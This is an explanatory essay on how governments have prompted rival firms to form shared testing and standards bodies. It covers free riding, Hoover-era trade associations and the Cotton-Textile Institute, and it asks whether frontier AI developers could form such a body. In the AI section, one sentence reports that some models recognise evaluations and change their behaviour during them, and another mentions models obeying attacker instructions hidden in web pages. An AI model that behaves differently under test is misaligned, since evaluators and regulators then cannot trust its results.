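# How governments prompt industries to form bodies for shared safety testing and standards, and whether AI developers could do the same

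## What is an industry testing and standards body, and how can a government prompt one?

An industry safety body is an organisation that tests products, writes safety standards or reviews its members' safety practices. Competing firms jointly fund it, sit on its committees and, in the stricter cases, let its inspectors into their plants. American nuclear power companies, for example, have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

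Some industries have gone for decades without a shared testing and standards body. A firm can often benefit from a joint effort without paying for it (economists call such a firm a free rider), so each firm waits for the others and nobody starts. Governments have often prompted firms to begin. Government prompting is any official act meant to create an industry body, from a minister's request to a law that requires one.

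In September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning their own standards body, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

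### Five kinds of organisation

"Industry body" can mean at least five kinds of organisation, which differ most in what they can do to a member that fails to meet a standard.

A trade association is an organisation of competing firms in one industry that acts on their shared concerns, mainly by lobbying. The IRS, the American tax agency, classes it as a business league, which is an association of people with a common business interest that does not carry on an ordinary business for profit. It may lobby for that interest without losing its tax exemption. Members' dues typically support it, according to the IRS's *Membership composition*. Chambers of commerce are in the same class, but they promote all the businesses in a community instead of one line of business, according to the IRS's *Exemption requirements*. A trade association has little power over its members. It can expel a firm, but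 the firm loses only its say in the lobbying and can keep trading as before.

A standards-writing organisation produces documents that provide rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Under the international definition given in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, a standard must also be established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. At ASTM International, one of the oldest of these organisations, more than 30,000 technical experts write the standards. They include manufacturers, testing laboratories, regulators and consumer advocates, according to ASTM International's *Consumer Guide*. Document sales and membership fees usually cover the cost. Following a standard is voluntary unless a government writes it into law, as ASTM International's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain.

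A body that writes standards may have no means of enforcing them. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), whose codes govern much American building work, says in a notice attached to its standards that it has no power to police compliance and does not test, inspect or certify products. Manufacturers still keep asking it to certify their products. NFPA Journal (2024) reported that the association's charitable status has kept it from offering compliance services, and that it has set up a separate for-profit company that can sell them.

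A testing laboratory takes a sample, follows a written method and reports the data. The manufacturer commonly pays for the test. Laboratories may be independent, but Carnahan and Phelps note that manufacturers and industry associations also own some. A laboratory that also certifies products can withhold its mark from those that fail. This hurts the manufacturer only if buyers care about the mark.

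A research consortium pools its members' money for research that no single member would pay for. For example, American chipmakers founded Sematech in 1987 to improve manufacturing methods across their industry. A consortium can cut off a firm that stops paying, but it doesn't evaluate anyone's products. It belongs on the list because a young industry may not yet know how to test for the risks it worries about, and someone has to work that out before a committee can agree on a method.

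A self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces rules for its industry, usually under a government regulator's supervision. FINRA, for example, oversees American brokerage firms and can fine or expel its members. Its *2026 Industry Snapshot* describes a private, not-for-profit body that is registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, has responsibilities under federal law and is funded mainly by fees. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three developers modelled their own body on FINRA. However, The Information reported that they meant to go ahead without government oversight, whereas FINRA's expulsions can put a broker out of business because the law backs them.

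### Agreeing on a test, running it and acting on the result

"Testing" often refers to three separate tasks: agreeing on what the test is, carrying it out, and acting on the result. One organisation may do all three, but often it does only some of them.

Agreeing on standards comes first because without agreement, test results mean little outside the laboratory that produced them. In the 1890s, installers within 100 miles of Boston followed nine different standards for fire sprinklers. Insurance executives wanted to end the confusion, and the meetings that followed produced a single sprinkler standard and, in 1896, the NFPA.

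Much of the eventual verdict on a product is settled when the standard is written. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element will pass dangerous pots. They also distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, but lets the maker choose the material. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter, which excludes a steel pipe however well it performs. Rivals on a standards committee have an interest in which kind it adopts, particularly if one of them already makes the prescribed design.

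A test only produces data. Someone must then review the evidence and issue what Carnahan and Phelps call an "attestation", a statement that the product meets the requirements. This is a certification if an independent party issues it and a supplier's declaration if the manufacturer does. A supplier's declaration suits cases where failure would do little harm or where penalties and recalls back it up. Either kind of attestation can go out of date, so many schemes add surveillance, in which someone later repeats some of the checks on samples from the factory or from shops.

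Acting on test results can be a separate job from writing standards or running tests, as American rules on workplace equipment show. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, requires independent approval for 39 types of product, including many kinds of electrical equipment. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the work is divided. Organisations such as ASTM International write the test standards. Private laboratories recognised by OSHA test and certify the products, then make follow-up inspections of production. OSHA inspectors visit workplaces, check equipment for a laboratory's mark and may penalise an employer if the mark is missing. OSHA also audits the laboratories.

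OSHA recognises only laboratories that are completely independent of the manufacturers and vendors whose products they certify. A laboratory that belonged to an association of those manufacturers would not qualify, even if it ran the same tests with the same instruments. Any industry that proposes to test itself has to address this lack of independence. Other schemes are less strict, and Carnahan and Phelps count trade associations among the organisations that run certification programmes.

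### The means of government prompting

*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the economic literature, gives the usual reasons for a government to leave this work to a private body. Firms know their own technology better than officials do, so they can write and amend rules more cheaply, and the industry, rather than the taxpayer, pays the running costs. Firms may also police each other willingly, because customers who cannot judge quality will blame the whole trade for one bad supplier. The survey also records the usual complaint, that firms use such powers to keep newcomers out and prices up, and quotes one economist's view that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset".

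A government that wants such a body has several means to hand, and they run roughly from the gentlest to the most forceful:

1. A request. In December 1911 President William Howard Taft told Congress that the country needed a "central organization" in touch with business associations and chambers of commerce, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce recounts.
2. Convening rivals in one room. Taft's Secretary of Commerce and Labor, Charles Nagel, then invited more than two thousand business organisations to Washington, where 700 delegates founded the Chamber in April 1912.
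3. Money or staff. The Defense Department paid about half of Sematech's early budget. A milder form is tax relief, such as the exemption from income tax that Congress gave business leagues in 1913, according to the IRS.
4. Relief from antitrust law, the law against agreements and conduct that restrict competition. In 1984 Congress reduced the damages that joint research ventures could face in antitrust suits, provided that they had notified the government of their plans.
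5. Making membership, or a body's approval, useful for contracts or licences. OSHA has no authority over manufacturers, but because employers must buy approved equipment, manufacturers go to the laboratories of their own accord.
6. Threatening regulation. Studies of advertising that Ogus reviews found that the industry's self-regulators turned aggressive only where they saw a threat of public intervention.
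7. Requiring a body by law. Federal law obliges nearly every American brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to FINRA.

The order is only rough, because a president who calls rivals together with a bill already drafted applies more force than an agency with a small grant to give away, and governments often use several of these means at once. The founding of the Chamber is also an easy case, since its members came from every trade and mostly did not compete. The Cotton-Textile Institute of 1926, which Herbert Hoover encouraged as Secretary of Commerce, had to hold together competing mill owners.

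Whether a remedy fits the reason no body exists matters as much as how forceful it is. Firms that are willing to cooperate but have never had an occasion to do so may need only an invitation. If they fear prosecution for talking to each other, an invitation won't help, but legal relief may. If firms are free riding, the government can aim for a selective benefit, which only members receive and which gives each firm its own reason to join, or it can legally require them to join. The effect of threatening to regulate an industry directly is harder to judge. Ogus observes that self-regulators may not believe such a threat, since direct regulation would cost the government a good deal.

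### Frontier developers and evaluations

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies, includes both those that train such models from scratch and those that significantly extend an existing model's abilities. California's law SB 53, from September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are sets of multiple-choice questions, and others have the model fix software or do office work in a simulated company. Others check for dangerous skills, such as the ability to help with a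 cyberattack. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing a model partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Developers have reasons to want shared safety tests. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models through four safety tests for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email or running code. On a scale from 0 (no agreement between the tests' rankings) to 1 (complete agreement), the tests scored 0.10, and random rankings would agree at least that well about 94 times in 100. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the tests covered three different risks and a model may refuse harmful requests yet obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Still, a developer that leads on one test and trails on the next has little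 to show a customer or a regulator. Tests of the same danger can also diverge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that results cannot be compared when testers have assumed different kinds of attacker. A careful developer could use a common test to prove that it was careful, and might spend less on answering every outsider's separate demands. A developer that looks good on its own tests would have less reason to agree to a common one. Agreement would not by itself make the results sound, since some models can now recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour during it, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes.

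## Why do some industries have no national association?

An industry can lack a national association even when every firm in it would gain from one. Economists usually attribute this to free riding, but firms may also want different things from an association, distrust each other, or worry that meeting would break the law.

### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, even if each of them would gain. Many social scientists had assumed that they would.

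He starts with firms in a competitive market. They would all like a higher price, and the price would rise if they all produced less. But a small firm that cut its own output would lose sales without moving the price. Each firm therefore does best to keep producing, given what the others are doing, and the price stays low.

An association faces the same difficulty because it produces collective goods. Olson defines a collective good as one that, if anyone in a group consumes it, cannot feasibly be withheld from the rest. A tariff is a collective good for an industry because it protects every firm, including those that didn't pay for the lobbying. So is a published safety standard, or a test method that any laboratory can copy. In a large group, a firm's own dues make almost no difference to whether it gets these benefits, so it has little reason to pay. Olson stresses that the problem remains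 even if all the firms agree on the goal and on how to reach it.

Olson argues that when one member leaves a large organisation, nobody else's bill rises enough to notice, so the departure doesn't lead others to leave. A firm therefore has no reason to pay out of fear that its refusal would set off the association's collapse. He also argues that loyalty or conviction isn't enough to fund a large group. No major modern state has managed to live on voluntary contributions, even though its citizens may be intensely patriotic and may depend on it for law and order. He concludes that a large group will organise only if someone compels its members to contribute or if contributors get a benefit that non-contributors don't.

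Small groups can escape the problem, and Olson gives the condition in simple algebra. Let C be the yearly cost of the collective good, V<sub>g</sub> its value to the whole group and V<sub>i</sub> its value to one firm. That firm gains by paying the entire cost itself if V<sub>i</sub> is greater than C. Dividing both sides by V<sub>g</sub> gives

F<sub>i</sub> > C / V<sub>g</sub>

where F<sub>i</sub> is the firm's share of the group's total gain. Among equal firms, this share shrinks as the group grows. Suppose that a laboratory costs a tenth of what it is worth to the industry. If there are nine equal firms, any one of them would profit from paying for all of it. If there are eleven, none would. Firms need not be equal, however, and one very large firm can meet the condition no matter how many small ones surround it.

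### A laboratory for twenty firms

Suppose a shared laboratory costs $30,000 a year and is worth $3,000 a year to each of 20 firms, or $60,000 in total. If the firms split the cost equally, each pays $1,500 a year and is $1,500 better off. But a firm that paid for the laboratory alone would lose $27,000 a year. Each firm receives one twentieth of the total gain, and by Olson's condition it would need more than half for that to be worthwhile.

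Suppose a firm expects the others to build the laboratory anyway. It gains $1,500 if it pays but the full $3,000 if it stays out, which would raise the other 19 firms' payments by about $79 each. All 20 firms can reason this way, and if they do, nobody builds the laboratory.

The firms could try to prevent free riding by agreeing that nobody pays unless all 20 sign. A firm that refused would then lose its $1,500 gain, so signing would be the better choice. However, because every signature is required, any of the 20 can demand to join for nothing, and the other 19 would still come out ahead if they gave in. Olson describes the same bargaining problem in price-fixing agreements, where one holdout can ruin the scheme for everyone else. A laboratory doesn't need all 20 firms, since 11 could pay $2,727 each and still gain a little, but each firm would rather be one of the nine that pay nothing.

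Two changes to the example can get the laboratory built. In the first, one firm has $35,000 a year at stake instead of $3,000, perhaps because it sells far more of the product. It gains $5,000 even after paying the whole bill. The other 19 firms then receive $57,000 in benefits for free, which Olson calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large firm will also tend to buy less testing than the industry needs. If an extra test rig cost $10,000 and was worth $9,000 to the large firm and $1,000 to each of the others, the large firm wouldn't buy it, even though the industry as a whole would be $18,000 better off with it.

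The other change is a selective benefit worth more than the $1,500 dues. Suppose only members may put the laboratory's mark on their products, and the mark brings each of them $1,600 in extra profit. A member now gains $3,100 and an outsider $3,000, so joining is more profitable even if the laboratory would exist anyway. The difference is only $100, so if running the mark added $200 to each member's dues, staying out would be more profitable again. The mark also won't increase sales until buyers recognise it, so it doesn't help the firms that have to found the body.

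| Situation | Firm's yearly gain if it pays | Firm's yearly gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No other firm pays | –$27,000 | $0 |
| The other 19 firms build the laboratory anyway | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| The same, with a members-only benefit worth $1,600 | $3,100 | $3,000 |
| No other firm pays, but this firm has $35,000 at stake | $5,000 | $0 |

By this reasoning, a few frontier AI developers, each with a lot at stake, should have less trouble paying for a shared laboratory than several hundred small mills would.

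### Obstacles that the arithmetic leaves out

The 20 firms in the example all want the same laboratory and disagree only about paying for it. Real firms often disagree about whether to have a common body at all.

Regional differences can keep an industry from forming a national association. Firms in different regions may pay different wages and own plants of different ages, so the same rule costs them different amounts. If a safety standard is worth $3,000 a year to every firm but costs firms with older plants in one region $4,000 a year to meet, those firms will oppose it even if someone else pays for the laboratory. Each region may also already have an association that suits it. Northern and Southern cotton mills in the United States were divided in this way. Martin and Swank (2012), in *Sectional Parties and Divided Business in the United States*, accept that the country's size and regional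 diversity made it harder for employers to act together. They add that because the home market was so large, manufacturers had less need of one another's support in selling abroad.

A firm may fear that a shared laboratory will expose its secrets to the competitors who fund it and sit on its committees. The laboratory may have to see a product before it goes on sale, and an inspector may have to see how the firm makes it. In the example, a firm that expected leaks to cost it more than $1,500 a year would refuse to join, even if its refusal ended the project. The leading firm often has the most to hide, and it may also be the firm with enough at stake to pay for the laboratory alone.

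Olson distinguishes goals that make firms welcome newcomers from goals that make them want fewer competitors. Firms seeking a tax cut want as many allies as possible, because each new member shares the cost without reducing the others' benefit. Firms that restrict output to raise the price want few competitors, because they lose every sale a newcomer makes. The same firms can pursue both kinds of goal at once, and standards can serve either. A test method that any maker can use is like the tax cut, but a design standard that only one maker already meets takes business from the rest. A firm that suspects its rivals of wanting such a design standard has a good reason to stay out of an association, or to join and oppose the standard.

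**Size.** Large firms that pay most of an association's dues usually expect most of the influence over it. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), by the political scientist Jack Walker, reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 215,000 members in 1981. They paid about $265 each on average, but dues ranged from $100 to more than $75,000. Although 91% of the member firms had fewer than 100 employees, the large corporations that paid the top rate dominated the board. A small manufacturer might well doubt that standards from such a body would suit it, but that doubt can also lead it to join. Walker concluded from interviews with association leaders that some small firms join because their trade association writes product codes that public buyers or local laws then adopt. These firms want to guard against a sudden change that would make their products unsaleable.

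Fear of antitrust law can keep competitors from forming an association. Competitors who agree on what they will sell may break the law, and a cautious company lawyer may advise against a meeting that a court would have allowed. Congress was responding to this kind of worry when it gave joint research ventures antitrust relief in 1984.

A new association competes with older ones for members' money and attention. Officials of the older associations have jobs and influence to protect, and a firm that already pays dues to two associations may be reluctant to join a third. American manufacturers founded the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) in Cincinnati in January 1895, according to the Hagley library's *Founding of the NAM and William McKinley* (2019), and the Chamber of Commerce followed in 1912. The two have competed for power ever since, while most other advanced countries had a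 single national body to represent employers, as Martin and Swank recount.

A large company can often build its own laboratory, so it gains little from a shared one. Traxler, who studies employer associations, considers companies far better able than anyone else in society to respond to economic change individually. He also treats joining an association, paying its fees and following its decisions as separate things. Olson's example is only about paying, but a safety body also needs its members to follow its standards.

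### Who pays to start an association

Olson's theory, taken strictly, predicts fewer associations than exist. Walker compared the groups in Washington to a swarm of bumblebees that kept flying although political scientists couldn't explain how, and wanted to know who had paid to start the groups.

In 1980 and 1981 he mailed a questionnaire to 913 national groups listed in a Washington directory and received 564 usable replies. All the groups were open to members and concerned with national policy. He left out trade unions and individual companies. Of the groups that replied, 179 drew their members mainly from profit-making business, and most of these were trade associations. Another 201 drew theirs from government and non-profit work, 67 drew on both sectors, and 117 were citizen groups that anyone could join.

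Walker asked each group whether it had received outside money when it began. Among business groups, 34% had, compared with 60% of groups from government and non-profit work and 89% of citizen groups. His explanation fits Olson's account of small groups. Firms in a narrow trade often know each other already, and their association can run for years on a tiny budget with no professional staff. A citizen group has to recruit strangers across the country, which takes staff and money from the start.

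Governments rarely gave the business groups start-up money. Only three of the 89 founded by 1945 reported a government grant, as did five of the 86 founded later, compared with 31% of the later groups from government and non-profit work. Older associations gave start-up money to only three of the 86 later business groups. This is weak evidence that older associations were protecting their position, since Walker didn't report how many new groups had asked them for help.

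These figures understate what governments did, because grants are only one way to prompt an industry to organise. A minister's invitation, for example, does not appear in an association's accounts. Walker believed that new laws on consumer protection, pollution and workplace safety had led businesses to organise in self-defence, though he gave no count of such cases. The figures also understate the role of rich patrons, the firms that Olson's theory would lead one to look for first. A corporation that pays half of an association's dues counts as a member, not as an outside source. In the 1940s, according to an earlier estimate that Walker cites, 5% of the NAM's members supplied about half of its funds.

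A larger gap is that the survey covered only groups that had survived until 1980. It left out industries that tried to organise and failed, as well as those that never tried, so the replies cannot show whether outside money determined which efforts succeeded. The survey was also about groups that take part in politics. ICPSR's *Activities and Maintenance Strategies of Interest Groups in the United States*, the archive entry for this survey and a second one in 1985, describes organisations with offices in Washington. A laboratory or inspection body that did no lobbying could easily have been left out.

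### Parties and the structure of the state

Unlike Walker, who compared groups within one country, Martin and Swank (2008) studied why employers in some countries built one encompassing body to deal with unions and the state, while employers elsewhere ended up with several competing groups. In *The Political Origins of Coordinated Capitalism*, they used data on 16 nations from 1900 to the 1930s and histories of the first national employers' associations in Denmark and the United States.

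In their statistical analysis, employers were organised more broadly in countries with proportional representation and several parties, and less broadly in federal countries, where regional governments share power with the national one. Employers were also better organised where workers were well organised, the economy was more developed and there was an older tradition of cooperation. The Danish and American histories support the political explanation, because employers in both countries initially wanted similar things but only the Danish employers got a unified association.

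Kuo's *Explaining Historical Employer Coordination* describes how the party system is supposed to affect whether employers organise nationally. Where several parties compete, one of them is likely to represent mainly business. That party has little hope of a majority, so it encourages employers to organise and settle matters directly with the unions rather than leave them to a parliament it can't control. Where there are only two parties, each includes some business interests among many others. Employers split between the parties and don't trust either to keep its promises, and party leaders who expect to win power outright see no reason to share it with an association.

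The early years of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) fit this account better than the idea that Americans were too individualistic to cooperate. *Sectional Parties, Divided Business* (Martin, 2006) shows that NAM's founders looked for ways to coordinate business and held views close to those of European manufacturers at the time. NAM became hostile to unions and regulation about a decade later. Britain is a useful check because it was not a federal state. *Party Politics and the Default Move from Coordination to Liberalism* (2013) compares Britain with Denmark and attributes the difference to party competition, which affected whether opponents blocked laws that employers wanted and whether parties of the right would delegate decisions to private bodies.

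With only sixteen countries, it is hard to separate causes that tend to occur together, such as proportional representation and strong unions. The associations also represented employers across many industries, mostly in dealings with labour, and did not test products. All industries in a country face the same parties and constitution. Federalism may help explain why American business as a whole was hard to unite, but it cannot explain why one American industry has a joint safety body and another has none.

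Kuo objects instead that Martin and Swank measured how widely employers were organised and assumed that organised employers cooperated with workers. Many early associations existed to defeat unions. They pooled money for lockouts, circulated blacklists and supplied strikebreakers. Kuo argues that firms first combined because organised labour threatened them all. They began bargaining with unions only when fighting them had become too expensive, and the state often had to enforce the new arrangement. He tests this account on Germany from the late nineteenth century to the years between the world wars.

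## How did Washington encourage national associations between 1917 and 1935?

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the government needed coal, oil, cloth and steel from industries with hundreds of competing firms. Officials could not bargain with every firm, so they looked for one committee in each industry to deal with. Firms that had kept away from their rivals now had an official reason to meet them. After the war, Herbert Hoover's Commerce Department tried to get similar cooperation by offering help, and in 1933 Congress gave the force of law to rules that industries wrote for themselves.

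### War committees and their successors

At first the Council of National Defense, a group of cabinet members who planned wartime supply, picked prominent executives to advise it. Critics objected that these men were advising the government on purchases from their own companies. From late 1917 the industries instead chose their own war service committees, and the Chamber of Commerce helped organise many of them. The War Industries Board had a section for each main commodity, and each section dealt with the matching industry committee.

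The board could appeal to a firm's patriotism and decide whose orders came first when materials ran short. *Herbert Hoover's Last Laugh* (Hart, 1998), a history of cooperation between American business and government, describes the board's aim as a middle course between running the factories and paying extortionate prices for their output. Many of the board's staff were "dollar-a-year" men, executives on loan from business, and some later worked with Hoover.

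The board closed soon after the armistice and the committees no longer had war orders to share out, but firms in coal and oil stayed organised. Soft-coal operators had founded the National Coal Association in 1917, as the government was moving to control the price of coal. In 1933 the association was among the groups that sought to work with President Franklin Roosevelt, according to Schultz's *Cotton Textile Institute*.

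The oil companies went on to write technical standards. During the war, officials had asked them only for fuel, and an industry committee under Alfred Bedford of Standard Oil of New Jersey coordinated the supply. While supplying it, drillers tried to pool equipment but found that pipes and threads from different makers did not fit. In March 1919 the companies founded the American Petroleum Institute to keep working together, and it published its first equipment standards in 1924.

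American firms had been combining long before the First World War. *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)* (Kirat and Marty, 2020) traces the case for managed competition to the years before 1917. Elbert Gary, the head of US Steel, held dinners at which steel executives announced their plans one by one, so that each could adjust to the others without a formal agreement. The war gave supporters of such arrangements a working model with government approval, which they wanted to extend into peacetime.

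### Hoover's Commerce Department

Hoover became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, during a steep recession. He believed that slumps came largely from ill-informed decisions. In his view, each firm reacted to bad news by cutting prices and output, which made conditions worse for the others. Firms could keep prices and output steady if trade associations collected and circulated better information. As Hart recounts, Hoover thought legislation "always clumsy". He wanted the government to help organise associations and give them technical support when they asked, but he opposed forcing firms to cooperate or giving associations power over them.

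Statistics were the most delicate part of the programme, because rivals who share figures on prices and output can use them to fix prices. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers who shared such figures. Hoover's department was therefore encouraging firms to exchange information for which the Justice Department might prosecute them. *Voluntary Cooperation vs. Regulatory Paternalism* (Robbins, 1982), a study of the lumber trade, cites records of correspondence between the two departments in February 1922 about what associations could lawfully do. The conflict lasted until 1925, when the Court was more lenient in cases about maple flooring and cement.

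The department also helped industries cut the number of sizes and models they made, a practice it called simplification. The idea came partly from the War Industries Board, whose conservation division had looked for waste in wartime production. In 1922 a new division of the Bureau of Standards, the department's technical laboratory, began a publicity campaign and offered firms a seven-step procedure. The main step was a conference, run by the trade association, where the industry agreed on a shorter list of sizes and models. The association then had to persuade its members to keep to it. Makers would gain longer production runs, and buyers could switch suppliers more easily because parts would be interchangeable.

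The Cotton-Textile Institute and the department cut the number of grades and sizes of Turkish towels from 74 to 6, according to *Business Cooperation*, a 1931 trade-magazine article. The canners' association helped to cut the varieties of tin can from hundreds to 27. *Business Cooperation* reports that there was practically no demand for the other 68 varieties of towel, so it was easy for manufacturers to agree on a standard that would lose them few sales.

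By the end of Hoover's time as secretary in 1928, the simplification division claimed that 95 industries had adopted its recommendations. The division estimated the benefit at $600 million, or about 3% of the $18 billion manufacturing sector. Hart is sceptical of the results. Some of the 95 cases were trivial, such as hotel china, and in others firms ignored what their association had agreed.

Washington also offered industries laboratory space. An industry could pay for a scientist, called a research associate, to work at the Bureau of Standards on questions chosen by a joint committee. This let the industry start joint research without building its own laboratory. The results had to be published and could not be patented, so firms that paid nothing could use them too. At its peak in 1929, the scheme had 98 research associates from 48 industries. It cost the bureau about $200,000 and outside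 sponsors an estimated $500,000. The Portland Cement Association sent eight associates, but Hart judged that most trade associations suffered too much quarrelling and defection to make long-term investments.

Hoover organised some bodies himself. He organised a trade association, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, in response to a fall in aircraft production from a rate of 21,000 a year at the armistice to 263 in 1922. He also organised the Central Committee on Lumber Standards, which worked with the bureau to simplify sizes and improve products. Robbins cites a July 1922 press release from the lumber association papers titled "Keeping the Government out of the Lumber Business", which suggests that fear of regulation also helped persuade lumbermen to cooperate. Robbins concludes that the lumber associations never achieved the stability their leaders wanted, because they could not relieve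 competition among lumbermen or from other industries.

The Federal Trade Commission also brought competitors together. When an unfair practice was common throughout an industry, the commission could invite all the firms to a conference and ask them to give it up at the same time, instead of filing 25, 50 or 100 separate complaints. It began these conferences in 1919 and had held them in nearly 200 industries by 1936, according to a speech by commission member Ferguson (1936) in *The Federal Trade Commission and the Cotton-Textile Industry*. Firms soon wanted to add promises to stop lawful practices that they considered bad business. The commission would not expressly approve these promises, but it accepted them as statements of the industry's opinion, provided they broke no law.

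### Two regions and one cotton association

Cotton manufacturers had been organised for decades by then, but in separate regional bodies with national-sounding names. Mill agents, overseers and superintendents formed an association in Boston in 1865 to spread technical information, according to SNAC's *Northern Textile Association*, an archival history. They renamed it the National Association of Cotton Manufacturers in 1906. Southern mill owners incorporated their own body in 1897 and called it the American Cotton Manufacturers Association from 1903, according to SNAC's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute*.

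Differences in labour law and unions gave the Northeast and the South opposing interests. Massachusetts limited women to 48 hours of work a week. Southern mills faced weaker unions and looser laws, and 51 mills had moved from the Northeast to the southern Piedmont by 1929, according to Storrs's *Gender and the Development of the Regulatory State* (1998). By January 1927 the South had about 48% of the country's spindles, which spin yarn, according to the Southern Railway System's *Textile Directory* (1927).

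Southern owners also ran their machines longer. A mill that adds a night shift gets more cloth from the same buildings and spindles, so each yard costs less. Textile World's *The Country And The Industry Pull Out Of The Depression* reports that 10 million of the South's 20 million spindles were running 24 hours a day in 1930. A national limit on running hours would therefore have cut output more in southern mills than in northern ones.

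The regions shared a glut of cloth. Mills had expanded to meet wartime demand, and silk and rayon were now taking their customers. The industry went from a net profit of $212 million in 1919 to a net loss of $43 million in 1926, according to Schultz. In July 1926, 80 manufacturers from 17 states met at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. According to *Time*'s *Business & Finance*, they represented nearly half of an industry with 37 million spindles in 3,000 mills. The article described them as wary because they were used to "sneaking up on one another". They held the formal organisation meeting of the Cotton-Textile Institute that October, according to Galambos's *The Cotton-Textile Institute and the Government* (1964).

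The known organisers of the institute were mill owners. John Law, a South Carolina manufacturer who had long worked for closer ties with New England, sat on the organising committee, according to Textile World. Frances Perkins, later Roosevelt's Secretary of Labor, told an interviewer for Columbia University that the institute was an effort by "cotton textile manufacturers of the better type" to analyse their own economic problem. Hart writes that they formed it "under the benevolent gaze of Secretary Hoover". Hoover's approval gave nervous competitors some assurance that Washington wanted them to meet, but it is weaker evidence of government initiative than his part in founding the aircraft association.

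The new body had a board of directors, an executive committee and separate groups for products such as carded yarn and narrow sheetings. Its leaders came from both regions. Henry Lippitt, a former senator from Rhode Island, was temporary president and then chairman, and Stuart Cramer, who had planned or equipped a third of the southern mills running during the war, was a vice-president. The institute chose a full-time president from outside the industry, Walker Hines, who had run the nation's railways for the government after the war. The regional associations continued, so a mill could take part in the national body without giving up its local one.

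The institute succeeded in getting rivals into one organisation. About two-thirds of manufacturers joined during the 1920s, according to Schultz. Galambos, citing the institute's own annual report, writes that support peaked at 88% of the industry in August 1932.

The institute also did useful work that didn't threaten any mill's output. Its staff collected statistics and taught mills a common way to calculate their costs. They sponsored a researcher at the Bureau of Standards to look for new uses for cotton, and promoted cotton as a fashionable fabric when women were turning to silk and rayon. Time reported that the yardage of printed cotton rose 28% in the first five months of 1929 compared with a year earlier. Hines was pleased with the campaign, but a rise over a few months doesn't show how much of it was due to the institute.

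### Why voluntary restraint failed

The institute's larger purpose was to stop mills from producing more cloth than they could sell at a profit. Its members faced the free-rider problem that Olson later described, and some were already ignoring their obligations by the autumn of 1927, according to Galambos.

The institute had no lawful way to punish them. An agreement to restrict output could have led to prosecution under antitrust law, and in December 1927 the institute's lawyer, Goldthwaite Dorr, went to confer with the Justice Department. Some members thought the officers too timid. Ward Thoron, a New England manufacturer, told a convention in 1930 that "the whole object of an Institute is to make one worthy of jail" and then to stay out of it. But the officers' caution was reasonable, since the Justice Department had the bolt, nut and rivet makers' association dissolved in 1931.

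In late 1930 the institute tried a less direct method, asking mills to stop employing women and minors at night from March 1931. Men's jobs in a mill depended on tasks that women usually did, and replacing the women with men would cost more, so the institute expected many mills to give up the night shift altogether. Storrs explains that the main target was the South, where 64% of mills reported using night shifts. The institute's leaders presented the plan as humanitarian, hoping to win over the public and keep the Justice Department from intervening.

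The institute eventually persuaded 80% of manufacturers to reduce their hours and output, according to Schultz. The remaining fifth could still undercut them, and those who had agreed could use loopholes. By 1932 some mills were running all night without women or minors.

Full compliance might not have been enough either. *Labor and Textiles* (Dunn and Hardy, 1931), a study written to help union organisers, reports one engineer's estimate that ending night work would do as much for the industry as stopping all cotton imports and tripling exports. But it also gives the opposing view that any rise in prices would bring idle machines back into use during the day. Mills used only 26.5 million of the country's 34 million spindles at any time in July 1930.

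In May 1933 the directors proposed a 40-hour week for workers and an 80-hour weekly limit for machines. Time reported that George Sloan, who had succeeded Hines as president, had found support from the owners of only 10 million of the industry's 30 million spindles. Nine months earlier, the institute had counted 88% of the industry as supporters. Some owners may not have had time to reply, but membership had also cost a mill far less than closing its machines for half the week would. Sloan said he would ask Roosevelt for help once the owners of 20 million spindles supported the proposal.

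### Codes with the force of law

Supporters of industrial planning had wanted compulsory cooperation for some time. In 1931 Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations coordinate production under federal supervision, with rules binding every company in an industry. Hoover, by then president, refused. Kirat and Marty see his refusal as consistent with his long-held view that firms should cooperate without the government forcing them to.

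The cotton institute's officers helped prepare the change under Roosevelt. According to Galambos, Hines wrote to Adolf Berle, one of Roosevelt's advisers, in February 1933 and sent a draft of points to the White House in March. Galambos notes that most people at the meetings about a new approach to antitrust law were lawyers and professional association leaders, and few were businessmen in the strict sense. They had spent years trying to run voluntary schemes without the power to enforce them, and their organisations stood to gain from a law that provided that power.

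Roosevelt used cotton to explain the problem in his radio talk of 7 May 1933. He said that perhaps 90% of cotton manufacturers would agree to end starvation wages and long hours, but that the other 10% could then undersell them. Three days later Sloan sent him a telegram.

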